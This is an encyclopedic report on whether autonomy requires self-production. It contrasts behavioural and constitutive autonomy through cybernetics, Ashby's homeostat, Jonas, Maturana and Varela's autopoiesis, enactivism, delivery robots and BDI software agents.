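# Does autonomy require a self-produced organisation, or can goals and models be supplied from outside?

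## Two senses of autonomy

In most of its uses, "autonomy" means self-governance, but researchers disagree about how much of its organisation, goals and models an autonomous system must produce itself. In artificial intelligence and robotics, a system usually counts as autonomous if it pursues goals without ongoing human control, even if a designer chose the goals, drew the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and supplied its world model, an internal structure that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the system's actions. Some theoretical biologists and cognitive scientists are much stricter. They call a system autonomous only if its own processes produce and maintain it as a distinct whole, as the chemistry of a living cell does, so that its goals arise from what it needs to keep existing. If they are right, no present robot or computer program is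 autonomous, however well it works without human control.

Lawyers and political theorists use "autonomy" to mean a right to self-government, and moral philosophers use it to mean the capacity to be one's own person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it. Both uses raise separate questions from the one in this report, where one side's standard example of an autonomous system is a bacterium, which has no rights and weighs no reasons.

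The names for the two positions come from *Autonomy* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007), a review for researchers in artificial life, the field that studies living systems by trying to build them. A system has behavioural autonomy if it acts flexibly and robustly without ongoing outside control, whoever supplied its goals. It has constitutive autonomy, which organisms have in addition to behavioural autonomy, if its own processes produce and maintain its identity as a distinct system.

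### Behavioural autonomy

Froese and colleagues found three uses of the word under the behavioural heading. Engineers use it most broadly, for machines that work without a person intervening. The roboticist Rodney Brooks meant untethered robots that carry their energy supply and computing power on board. Some authors even apply the word to remotely controlled vehicles on Mars. Rolf Pfeifer was stricter and required an autonomous agent to function without human intervention, supervision or instruction. A machine could meet these requirements while running a routine its programmer had fixed in every detail. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano objected that such a machine is hardly autonomous, because the experimenter largely dictates its behaviour.

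Other researchers require an autonomous system to satisfy goals. Randall Beer's definition from 1995 covers any embodied system designed to satisfy "internal or external goals" by its own actions over a long interaction with its environment. Because the goals can be external, the definition includes every robot with an assigned task. Stan Franklin wrote that the one overriding concern of any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", is what to do next. Froese and colleagues advise reading such talk of concerns and agendas as loose metaphor.

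A third use of "autonomy" concerns how well a system performs. Tim Smithers reserved the term for systems that achieve particular tasks in real environments "reliably and robustly". This usage grew partly out of frustration with classical AI, whose programs reasoned over explicit symbols and tended to cope badly with the disorder of such environments.

None of these uses depends on how the system got its identity, which is Froese and colleagues' term for being one thing with a boundary. They list three possibilities. The system can constitute its own identity, as all organisms do. A designer can impose it, as in evolutionary robotics, where an experimenter breeds robot controllers by selection and decides beforehand what counts as one individual. Or a component can represent it explicitly, as the central controller does in a classical AI program. Behavioural autonomy is compatible with all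 three, so its defenders see at most a difference of degree between an animal and a robot.

### Constitutive autonomy

The constitutive sense descends from the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela in the 1970s. They coined the term autopoiesis for the organisation of a network of processes that regenerates the components and the boundary making it up, as in a living cell. Varela later extended the idea, in a formal definition of 1979, to systems such as the nervous system that do not literally manufacture all their parts. His definition rests on operational closure: every process in a system depends on, and helps to enable, other processes in the same system. (Some authors, Varela among them, write "organisational closure".)

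The enactive approach grounds mind and agency in the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) give a procedure for identifying operational closure. A scientist intervenes on one process after another and records what happens to the rest. Turning the dial of a thermostat changes the room temperature, but regulation continues, so the effect is merely contextual. Unplugging the air conditioner stops regulation, so the running of the air conditioner is an enabling condition. Each time the scientist finds an enabling condition, she draws an arrow from the process she disturbed to the process that stopped. A set of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow arriving from another member and an arrow leaving to another member.

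A cell has closure because its membrane and its internal reactions maintain each other. The membrane holds the catalysts together, and without it they would drift apart and the reactions would slow down or stop. The reactions in turn produce the material that repairs the membrane. A system with closure in this sense can still depend on its surroundings. A cell takes in food and gives off waste, and plants need sunlight, which they do not produce. Whether a system has closure does not depend on the observer's preferences, although a scientist who never looks at the membrane will miss this mutual dependence.

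Closure alone is a weak condition, as Di Paolo and Thompson concede. In a cellular automaton, a computer grid in which each square updates according to its neighbours, a frozen pattern can satisfy it trivially, since every square stays as it is because its neighbours do. They therefore add precariousness, the condition that the component processes would run down without the network that sustains them. A process that would survive on outside support if the network were removed is not precarious. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish the aspects of a system that are hardwired from the outset from those that fall apart without ongoing maintenance. In the enactive approach, autonomy is operational closure and precariousness together. Agency requires more. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a recent statement of the constitutive view, treats closure as a basis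 on which agency can develop, but not yet as agency.

The viability of a system that can fall apart is the range of conditions within which it can continue to exist. Adaptivity is the capacity to detect and counter tendencies towards the edge of that range before the system reaches it. Non-constitutive accounts of autonomy can also use the concept of viability. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defines a form of behavioural autonomy as keeping essential variables within viability limits by adjusting how the system interacts with its environment. A programmer can write such limits into a simulated robot, such as a minimum battery charge, but constitutive theorists want the limits to follow from how the system makes itself.

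Goals can likewise be intrinsic, arising from the system's own organisation, or extrinsic, assigned by a designer, user or observer. Enactivists claim that a precarious, self-producing system has at least one intrinsic goal, its own continuation, and that other things become good or bad for it in relation to that goal.

### Too easy and too hard

Froese and colleagues were not satisfied with either sense. Behavioural autonomy applies to animals and artefacts, but its requirements are so easy to meet that the concept risks becoming meaningless. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), a paper on software agents, illustrates the problem. If an autonomous agent is anything that acts without direct intervention and controls its own actions and internal state, then a simple thermostat qualifies, and so does the kind of small background program that computers have run for decades.

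Constitutive autonomy has a more exact definition, but it applies to almost nothing except organisms. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe accepted this consequence in 1974, when they judged machines non-autonomous because "their realization and permanence as unities is not related to their operation". Froese and colleagues found it awkward for their own field, because it would mean that most work in artificial life could not explain autonomy. They proposed treating the two senses as separate dimensions of one concept, but left open whether the constitutive dimension comes in degrees.

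Recent papers still distinguish senses of autonomy, but not always the same ones. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates weak autonomy, choosing actions under externally defined goals, from strong autonomy, setting one's own goals and values. Despite the paper's title, strong autonomy differs from constitutive autonomy, because a program that generated its own goals would be strongly autonomous even if engineers had built and maintained every part of it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rejects the origin of goals as a criterion and counts an agent as autonomous when no one retains authority over its behaviour, even if its maker supplied its goals. A writer who says that a machine is not autonomous may therefore be making any of at least three claims, which need separate arguments: that someone else chose its goals, that someone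 else is entitled to overrule it, or that it does not produce itself.

### A thermostat, a delivery robot and a bacterium

A thermostat, a robot and a bacterium illustrate the difference. The thermostat switches a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The robot is one of more than 20 that Woowa Brothers, the operator of the Korean food delivery platform Baemin, runs around a store in Seoul. The bacterium is *Escherichia coli*, which is common in the gut and in laboratories.

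The robot does well on behavioural autonomy. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports company figures that the robots cover 99.2 per cent of their travel distance without human intervention. The figure is a share of distance, not of journeys as the title states. One remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots and receives a task only when a robot needs help. This satisfies the engineers' usual notion of autonomy almost completely, but it falls short of Pfeifer's because a person still stands by and every delivery begins with an instruction.

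A manufacturer set the thermostat's boundary, and even then the boundary is partly a convention. One can count the system as the device on the wall, the device with the heater, or the whole heated room, and nothing in the way it works favours one choice. The robot's boundary is more obvious, but engineers designed it. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) reports that the newest model weighs 8 per cent less than its predecessor, which brings it below 100 kilograms, a threshold in Korea's safety certification standards for outdoor robots. The company decided on the new body in the context of that legal limit, and the robot's own activity played no part. *E. coli*, by contrast, builds its own envelope out of what it takes in. The envelope makes up about a third of the cell's dry weight, according to *Analysis of proteome adaptation reveals a key role of the bacterial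 envelope* (Schink, Ammar and colleagues, 2022).

The thermostat's goals are extrinsic, and so are the delivery robot's. The manufacturer made the thermostat to hold a temperature, and the householder chooses which one. The robot carries orders that customers place. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) describes the same arrangement on American campuses, where students order through platforms such as Grubhub. The robot's map is only partly supplied from outside. Woowa Brothers developed a system that updates the map from data the robots gather on their rounds, so the robots' own movements shape its content, but the company decided that there should be a map and what it should be for.

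A bacterium swims towards some chemicals and away from others without anyone assigning it the task, and Di Paolo and Thompson point to evidence that this behaviour can depend on metabolism. In some species, cells are not attracted to a substance that excites the same sensors as a food but that they cannot digest. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops them moving towards that attractant but not towards others. In these species, though not in bacteria generally, what attracts the cell is tied to what currently sustains it. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), a thesis on the forerunners of cells, distinguishes how a lineage acquired its traits over many generations from what keeps an individual cell going now. The objection that natural selection set the goal from outside, much as an engineer would, merges the two. Constitutive theorists locate the goal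 in the upkeep of the individual.

When a thermostat fails, the room gets cold but the thermostat stays on the wall. It works through a feedback loop, in which the heater warms the air and the warm air trips the switch, but it lacks operational closure. The switch's existence doesn't depend on the heater running, and the sensor would still read the temperature if someone removed the heater.

The GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* describes two crashes two days apart, both involving the glass of a bus shelter. In one, three sensors failed at once. In the other, a remote operator chose a bad route in poor light. A crash can break a robot, but a robot that merely stops delivering remains a robot. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* explains that fuel moves a machine's existing structure and does not build or repair it, so the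 machine persists whether or not it performs its function. A company may scrap a robot that performs badly, but then its owners decide whether it survives.

*E. coli* has no such slack. Schink, Ammar and colleagues grew the bacteria on a carbon source, washed them and put them in a medium without one. The number of living cells then fell exponentially. Two antibiotics that attack the outer membrane, part of the cell's envelope, were added 24 hours into starvation. One killed the entire population within a day and the other within two. Extra magnesium, which stabilises the membrane, cut the death rate by 40 per cent. A cell without food cannot maintain itself, and a cell with a damaged envelope dies. These are the two arrows of Di Paolo and Thompson's loop, although the antibiotic experiment tested the second only in cells that were already starving.

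Some microbes, however, survive hard times by shutting down their metabolism almost entirely, and a dried seed can remain dormant for years. A dormant spore seems to persist without activity, rather like a robot with a flat battery. The thesis on protocells cites the Hungarian biochemist Tibor Gánti's answer, that dormant things are not currently alive but have the potential for life. A constitutive theorist can say the same of autonomy, but must then accept that an organism may lose its autonomy for a while and regain it.

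In 2007, Froese and colleagues concluded that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour, but that the vast majority of research had not addressed how an agent's identity and viability limits could emerge from its own operation. The Seoul robots fit that description. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level since the service began in February 2025, and the head of the company's robotics laboratory told Lee that his team had "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system". Those were decisions about driving, and people still build the robots, repair them and choose where they go.

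## From feedback machines to autopoiesis (1943–1979)

Immanuel Kant contrasted machines with self-producing things in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) by comparing a watch with an organism. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch cannot replace a missing part, mend itself or make more watches. Its cause lies outside it, in a watchmaker who had an idea of the whole. The parts of an organism, however, produce one another. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, but he held that people can only judge organisms as if they had purposes and cannot know that they do. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, thought that Hans Jonas's philosophy of the organism and the theory of autopoiesis had converged on Kant's problem and made progress possible. Before either appeared, the founders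 of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had defined purpose in a way that applied equally to organisms and machines.

### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to estimate where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces a founding essay of cybernetics to this work. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it). They deliberately left out its internal organisation.

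In their scheme, behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so the flight of a thrown stone is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague and tried to base purpose on voluntary action. Someone who carries a glass of water to her mouth chooses that result, not a sequence of muscle contractions, so they regarded the purpose of the act as a physiological fact. Few machines have a comparable purpose of their own. A clock serves its owner's purpose but moves towards no final condition, and a gun works just as well when fired at random. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

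The torpedo differs from the gun because it uses negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, the steering reduces the error, and new signals guide the next correction. The present error controls the behaviour, so the explanation needs no future cause. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology, explanation by purposes, had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Under their definition, a teleological system can be completely deterministic.

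They supported the comparison between machines and animals with a medical case. A machine that follows a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal in the opposite direction, overshoot again and miss the light in ever wider swings. Similarly, when patients with disease of the cerebellum lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They therefore suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. They also ranked feedback behaviour by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba follows a source, a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both.

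The definition is loose about how much feedback purposeful behaviour requires. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the snake gets no signal from the frog once the strike has started. Yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal is necessary at some time. If a single glance before the strike is enough, the definition requires much less than the continuous correction that made the torpedo a good example.

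The word "intrinsically" can also mislead. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses it because homing in on a target is part of the torpedo's own performance, whereas aiming is not part of the gun's. But the torpedo's goal is extrinsic in the sense of the later debate, because a navy chose it and it did not arise from the torpedo's organisation. The paper's method could not have revealed this difference, since it begins with an object that the investigator has already separated from its surroundings. The paper does report deep structural differences between organisms and machines, but they concern materials, energy and speed, not what makes and maintains the parts. It expects that engineers might one day design robots with the structure of a mammal as well as its behaviour, and remarks that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory.

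### A machine that changed its own settings

A torpedo's designer fixes the circuit between its sensor and its rudder. If someone crossed the wires, feedback would drive the torpedo away from the target, and nothing in the torpedo would correct the fault. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a mechanism that could find a working circuit by itself. In 1947 he built the homeostat. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as four interconnected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents that would let the whole system resist outside disturbances.

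Each unit had a pivoted magnet whose position set the current that the unit sent to the others, and the currents it received from them moved the magnet. Ashby wanted every magnet to stay near the middle of its range. Whether they did depended on the strength and direction of the connections. With some settings, a push on one magnet died away, but with others it grew as it went round the circuit, until the magnets swung to their limits.

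When a magnet left its permitted range, a stepping switch in that unit replaced the current settings with another set, which Ashby had chosen at random in advance. If the new arrangement was stable, the magnets returned to the middle and the switching stopped. Otherwise, a magnet went out of range again and its unit's switch moved to the next position. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, arrangements. The homeostat contained no information about which of these would work, so it kept changing until it reached one that did. Ashby called this ability ultrastability, and he called the quantities that must stay within limits, such as an animal's body temperature, essential variables.

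Asaro credits Ashby's theory with explaining learning and biological adaptation by a single type of physical mechanism, and notes that the homeostat's goal-directed search became central to artificial intelligence. Ashby and Roger Conant later proved a theorem linking good regulation to having a model. Roboticists also borrowed Ashby's switching principle.

The homeostat depended less on its designer than the torpedo did, since Ashby did not choose the circuit on which it settled. He did choose what it had to keep constant and how far a magnet could stray. A mammal dies if its body temperature stays far outside its range, but a homeostat that never found a stable arrangement would have stayed intact and gone on switching. The homeostat also lacked adaptivity as enactivists later defined it, because it reacted only after a variable had crossed its limit.

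### Jonas's objection

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas answered the cyberneticians in his essay "Cybernetics and Purpose" (1953), using their example of the target-seeking torpedo. The 1943 essay had located the torpedo's purpose in the feedback between its sensor and its steering. Jonas replied that feedback describes how parts interact but does not show that there is a whole to which the purpose belongs. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it, and a better sensor would make it more useful to them without making the purpose its own.

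Jonas argues that an animal is a whole because of its metabolism. It must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist, so it has needs, and need or feeling connects what it perceives with what it does. A homing torpedo has a sensor and a rudder, but it has no concerns of its own that hitting or missing the target could affect. It also exists whether or not its mechanism is running, while an organism that stops metabolising for good no longer exists as an organism.

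A cybernetician could reply that the 1943 definition covers observable behaviour and never implied that a torpedo was a subject with concerns. Jonas's demand for a whole also needs a test that doesn't rely on feeling, because nobody can observe from outside whether an amoeba feels a need. His objection becomes much stronger if someone can specify, purely in terms of mechanism, when a collection of parts is a whole in its own right. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela supplied such a criterion, although Weber and Varela describe the autopoiesis school as independent of Jonas's thought.

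### The definition of autopoiesis

Maturana came to the problem through teaching biology to medical students after he returned to Chile in 1960. They wanted to know what had begun with the first living systems and stayed the same ever since. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he could not tell when the list was complete unless he already knew what a living system was, as he recalls in his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, calls such a list the characteristics answer to the question of what life is, and contrasts it with the components answer, which lists the molecules and reactions that living things contain. Maturana wanted to identify a kind of organisation instead.

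His laboratory work on colour vision led him in the same direction. He could not explain the colours people see by mapping the light from objects onto retinal activity, because many different mixtures of light look the same. He and his colleagues instead related retinal activity to the observer's experience of colour. They treated the nervous system as a closed network in which outside events can trigger activity but do not determine it. In 1968 he accepted an invitation to the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. The following year he first described living systems as unities that exist through the circular production of their own components.

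Maturana and Varela set out the full theory in an essay first published in Chile in 1972. They call organisms machines, meaning that relations between components explain how organisms work. A machine's organisation is the set of relations that makes it a machine of a certain kind. Its structure is the actual relations among the components of one concrete example. The same organisation can therefore exist in different materials. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, place the theory in a wider tradition that studies living systems mainly through their organisation and not only through the intrinsic properties of their components.

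Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. Through their interactions, these components continuously regenerate the network that produced them. They also fix the extent of the network, which makes the machine a concrete unity in the space where they exist. A cell can replace its molecules and change its shape considerably while this organisation stays the same, but it disintegrates if the network of production breaks down.

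Maturana and Varela count autopoietic machines as homeostatic, meaning that they hold some variable constant. That variable is the machine's own organisation, the set of relations without which there would be no machine. Ashby's essential variables, by contrast, are properties of a machine that already exists.

Maturana and Varela also require that all feedback in a homeostatic machine be internal to it. If a machine's output affects its input through the environment, they say, then the machine being described is really a larger one that includes the environment. The torpedo's feedback passes through the water and the target, so by this rule it belongs to the torpedo and target together. This makes Jonas's doubt a technical point, because the feedback that was supposed to give the torpedo a purpose does not show that the torpedo is what has the purpose.

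Neither a car nor a crystal is autopoietic. A car is an organised set of processes, but separate processes in a factory produce its parts, independently of how the car runs. Maturana and Varela call a machine allopoietic if its functioning produces something different from itself. A crystal is a natural unity, but a fixed spatial arrangement defines it. A cell also has a spatial arrangement at any instant, but that arrangement cannot define it as autopoietic, because autopoiesis requires ongoing production.

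In this theory, autopoietic machines have four properties. They are autonomous, because they subordinate every change to maintaining their own organisation. They have individuality, because they maintain an identity that does not depend on an observer. They are unities whose operation specifies their boundaries. Finally, they have no inputs or outputs. Outside events can disturb them and they compensate by changing internally, but these disturbances and changes count as inputs and outputs only for an observer who places the machine in a wider setting.

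Such an observer makes no mistake as long as she does not take her description for an account of the machine's organisation. A brewer can treat yeast as a device that turns sugar into alcohol, and the yeast goes on producing itself as before. Maturana and Varela say explicitly that an autopoietic machine can become an allopoietic component of a larger system without changing its own organisation. On their theory, a system can therefore serve an extrinsic goal, such as a role in someone else's plan, and still have constitutive autonomy.

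Autopoiesis, as Maturana and Varela first presented it, does not give a system intrinsic goals either. They devote a chapter of the essay to arguing that biology can do without purposes. They hold that aims and functions belong to the descriptions an observer gives when she puts a machine into a wider context. A machine's organisation consists only of relations between components and rules for their interactions, and each state follows necessarily from these. They apply this to autopoietic and allopoietic machines alike. Maturana recalls that he had to reject the notions of purpose, goal and function to describe living systems as autonomous, because each refers to something beyond the system.

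In 1972, Maturana and Varela agreed with Jonas that a torpedo has no purpose of its own, but they would have said the same of a bacterium. The enactive claim that a self-producing system has at least one goal, its own continuation, came later and contradicted the original theory. Anyone who argues from self-production to goals needs a further premise that the definition of autopoiesis does not provide.

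### A cell on a grid

The theory reached English-speaking readers in Varela, Maturana and Uribe's *Autopoiesis* (1974). The paper's computer model was meant to show that autopoietic organisation could work in something simpler than any living cell and could arise spontaneously from separate elements.

The model runs on a rectangular grid. Each position holds a particle of substrate (the raw material), a catalyst, a link or nothing. At the start, one or a few positions hold catalysts and the rest hold substrate. The program then repeats the following operations.

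1. Particles move at random to neighbouring positions. Substrate is the lightest kind and can move only into holes. Links and catalysts are heavier, so they push substrate aside or change places with it, and a catalyst can also displace a free link.
2. If two substrate particles lie side by side next to a catalyst, they combine into one link. Each catalyst produces at most one link per time step, and because two particles have become one, a hole remains.
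3. Every link, free or bonded, has the same small probability of disintegrating at each step.
4. Neighbouring links bond. A link can have at most two bonds, and the angle between them cannot be less than 90 degrees, so the links form unbranched chains. Once bonded, a link no longer moves.

Sometimes a chain closes on itself with a catalyst inside and works as a membrane. Substrate can pass through its single layer of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. Substrate therefore continues to enter, and the catalyst turns it into new links that stay inside. When a link in the membrane disintegrates, a free link from the interior may drift into the gap and bond with the broken ends, which closes the membrane again. The links produced inside keep the membrane whole, and it holds them close to where repairs will be needed.

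Repair is slow compared with decay because substrate has to diffuse in, a link has to form, and the link has to drift to the right place, all at random. Each link decays at the same rate, so a longer membrane loses links more often, and the decay rate limits how large a membrane can be. Varela, Maturana and Uribe report that no structure survived unless the probability of disintegration was below about 0.01 per step. The smallest membrane that encloses any space has roughly ten links, so at a probability of 0.01 it would lose one about every ten steps.

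Stopping the program while a membrane surrounds a catalyst would leave every particle in place, but the result would be what they call a crystal. The chain of links alone is allopoietic, because the processes that produce links are not part of what makes it a chain. Only the whole arrangement of catalyst, production and membrane meets the definition of autopoiesis.

When McMullin and Varela (1997) programmed the model again, they found that it depended on a rule missing from the 1974 description. The rule, which they called chain-based bond inhibition, prevents a free link from bonding while it is next to links in a chain. Without it, links inside the membrane tend to bond with each other. Bonded links cannot move, so the interior fills with fragments and no link is free to reach a gap in the membrane. McMullin and Varela rediscovered the rule only by examining unpublished source code for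 an early version of the program, and they used the episode to argue that researchers should publish complete software along with their results.

With the extra rule, the new model did produce autopoietic organisation that emerged spontaneously and persisted. The correction therefore preserves the main claim that local interactions can yield a self-repairing unity without any component that represents the whole, but it also shows how much the result depends on the right interactions. Varela, Maturana and Uribe had already said that the components of an autopoietic system cannot be simple in their properties, and that specificity, linkage, mobility and decay were all indispensable in their model. Chemistry provides such properties in a cell, whereas programmers chose them for the grid, including a rule that kept the repair material mobile. The simulated membrane formed and repaired itself,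 but it did so under laws and from ingredients that the programmers supplied. A separate dispute arose over whether such a membrane is really autopoietic or only represents something that would be. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's related work on organisms also figures in that dispute.

### "By constitution non-autonomous"

Constitutive theorists take their verdict on robots from *Autopoiesis*. It calls allopoietic systems in general "by constitution non-autonomous" and gives the example of a ribosome, the particle that assembles proteins in a cell. The standard is strict. A ribosome contains proteins that ribosomes made, but it still counts as allopoietic because processes other than its own operation put it together as a unit. A robot that machined spare gears for its own joints would be allopoietic for the same reason. Froese and colleagues later applied the verdict to all current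 robots and to most, if not all, artificial agents.

The paper ends with a six-step test for whether a system is autopoietic. An investigator first asks whether the system has identifiable boundaries, whether it has components she can describe, and whether the components' properties account for their interactions. She then checks that the parts of the boundary hold together through their own properties and interactions. If they do not, she is drawing the boundary herself. Last, she asks whether interactions among the system's components produce the parts of the boundary, and whether they also produce all the other components.

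This last requirement has an exception for a component that nothing in the system produces, provided it is a permanent and necessary participant in the production of others. Without this exception, the model would fail the test, because the programmers put the catalyst on the grid and no reaction there produces it. So even by the founders' own test, an autopoietic system can contain something essential that came from outside, as long as the system makes its boundary and its other components.

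A delivery robot fails the test at the fifth step because nothing it does produces its casing. It arguably passes the fourth, because screws and rigid panels hold the casing together regardless of who is looking. A crystal passes the fourth step too. This conflicts with the statement in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* that observers define the boundaries of allopoietic machines. The statement fits a thermostat, whose boundary an observer can draw to include or exclude the heater, but it does not fit a solid object that moves as one piece. The test implies a more defensible position, that a robot may have a boundary of its own but does not produce it.

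Maturana and Varela reason that an allopoietic machine is not autonomous because it subordinates its changes to the production of something other than itself. This follows easily from their theory, which defines autonomy as a consequence of autopoiesis. A roboticist who uses "autonomous" to mean capable of flexible action without outside control has no reason to disagree, since the argument is not about that ability. To show that she is missing something, a constitutive theorist has to show that self-production explains some further feature of agents, such as having goals. Maturana and Varela did not attempt this in their papers of the 1970s, and their view of purpose gave them no reason to.

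### Autonomy beyond the living cell

If autonomy comes only from autopoiesis, as the 1974 position held, then a nervous system or a society cannot be autonomous in its own right, because neither works by synthesising molecules and enclosing them in a membrane. This was inconvenient even for people who accepted the position. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela (1979) tried to characterise autonomy in general, in living systems and others, by keeping what the cell had shown about autonomy without requiring the cell's chemistry.

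Froese and colleagues quote the definition he arrived at. The processes in an autonomous system form a network in which they recursively depend on each other for their own generation and realisation, and they constitute the system as a unity recognisable in the space, or domain, where they exist. Like the definition of autopoiesis, this one describes a network that regenerates itself and results in a unity, but here the network consists of processes that sustain processes, and they need not make or destroy physical components. In a nervous system, for example, the activity of neurons depends on the activity of other neurons. The cells and their chemistry are necessary, but the network of activity does not have to produce them to count as closed.

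In his Closure Thesis, Varela proposed that every autonomous system is operationally closed. Autopoietic systems thus became one prominent kind of autonomous system. As worded, the thesis makes closure necessary for autonomy but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Di Paolo and Thompson later denied that closure was sufficient and added precariousness as a further condition.

The original theory had less need of that condition, because decay was one of the indispensable properties in the 1974 model, and a membrane that stopped replacing its links would soon fall apart. When Varela removed the production and destruction of components from the definition, he also removed the guarantee that the system would run down without its own activity. The wider concept could cover nervous systems, but it no longer implied that a system has to keep going in order to exist, which was the part of the theory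 that most resembled Jonas's point about organisms.

Varela paired autonomy, literally "self-law", with its opposite, which he called allonomy, or external law. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* contrasts systems whose control results from their own constitution with systems that can be controlled from outside. This brings his concept closer to the engineers' usage, but the engineers ask who is in control while the machine operates, whereas Varela asked what makes the system the kind of thing it is. A robot that drives without supervision can still get its whole constitution from its manufacturer.

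Varela did not think artificial systems were excluded for ever. Froese and colleagues quote his remark that if his and Maturana's account of living systems is adequate, such systems "could be made at will". He added that whether anyone should make one was an ethical problem. In their 1972 essay, Maturana and Varela had already rejected the idea that people could never manufacture a living thing. They suspected that this idea came from a fear of losing one's awe of life if life could be designed, and they called this nonsense.

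An autopoietic system can therefore have a human maker. A chemist could assemble the first membrane and catalysts, and the result would be autonomous if its own processes regenerated them from then on. A robot that relies on engineers to maintain it does not meet this condition. Varela also held that no system could be partly autopoietic. Froese and colleagues quote him as saying that the establishment of an autopoietic system "cannot be a gradual process". This is easy to accept in the grid model, where a chain of links either closes round a catalyst or does not. It is harder to apply to a chemist's half-successful attempts, which might produce only some of their components.

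Varela, Maturana and Uribe proposed one such experiment in 1974. Chemists could already make liposomes, which are small bubbles with a membrane of fatty molecules. A liposome would be autopoietic if reactions inside it produced the molecules of its membrane, and could do so only at the concentrations that the membrane maintained. Nobody had tried this yet. In *Patterns of Life* (1997), Varela named building artificial living things as one of the two main motivations of artificial life research, because it could serve as a proof for competing claims about what life is.

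## Agents with explicit goals, beliefs and motivations (1987–1997)

AI researchers of the late 1980s and 1990s wanted programs that could decide what to do in a changing world. Few tried to build anything that produced itself, but their work contains the strongest case for autonomy without self-production. Someone who weighs several aims, settles on one, keeps to it through small setbacks and gives it up when it becomes hopeless governs herself. She did not choose the desires that nature and upbringing gave her, but few people would call her less autonomous for that. If autonomy is this kind of control over action, a program can have it no matter who wrote the program or repairs the computer.

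### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman supplied the theory of action in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that intentions are distinct mental states that cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. A woman who intends to fly to Sydney on Friday has stopped considering whether to go. She works out how to get to the airport and turns down a lunch that would make her miss the flight. People need intentions because they have limited time to think and cannot reconsider every decision whenever something changes.

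Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, applied the idea to software for tasks such as air traffic management. They argue that such software needs beliefs, a store of what it has learned, because no single sensor reading shows the whole situation. It also needs desires, a record of its objectives and their priorities. Intentions are harder to justify, because in classical decision theory a program can do without them by recalculating the best action whenever the situation changes. But the wind can shift during the calculation, and a program that always recalculates may act too late. An ordinary program has the opposite fault of running to the end even if its task has become pointless. Rao and Georgeff therefore store the chosen course of action as an intention, which the program reconsiders only when something significant happens.

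Their main example is OASIS, an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others that modelled the wind, checked trajectories and set the landing order, up to 70 or 80 agents at once. The system sent its directives to flow controllers.

Suppose the agent for flight QF001 has the desire to land at 19:00, and a new wind report means the aircraft will be two minutes late. The report joins a queue of events, and the agent updates its beliefs, which are a list of plain facts about the present. It then generates options from a library of plans, each of which specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it can work, and a body of actions and subgoals. The predicted delay might trigger one plan for flying faster and another for shortening the route, but the second is ruled out if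 no shorter route is open. The agent then deliberates, selects the faster trajectory and adds that plan to its stack of intentions. If the next step is a basic action, such as requesting a change of speed, the agent performs it. It then collects any events that have occurred since, deletes desires it has achieved and intentions it can no longer carry out, and starts the next cycle.

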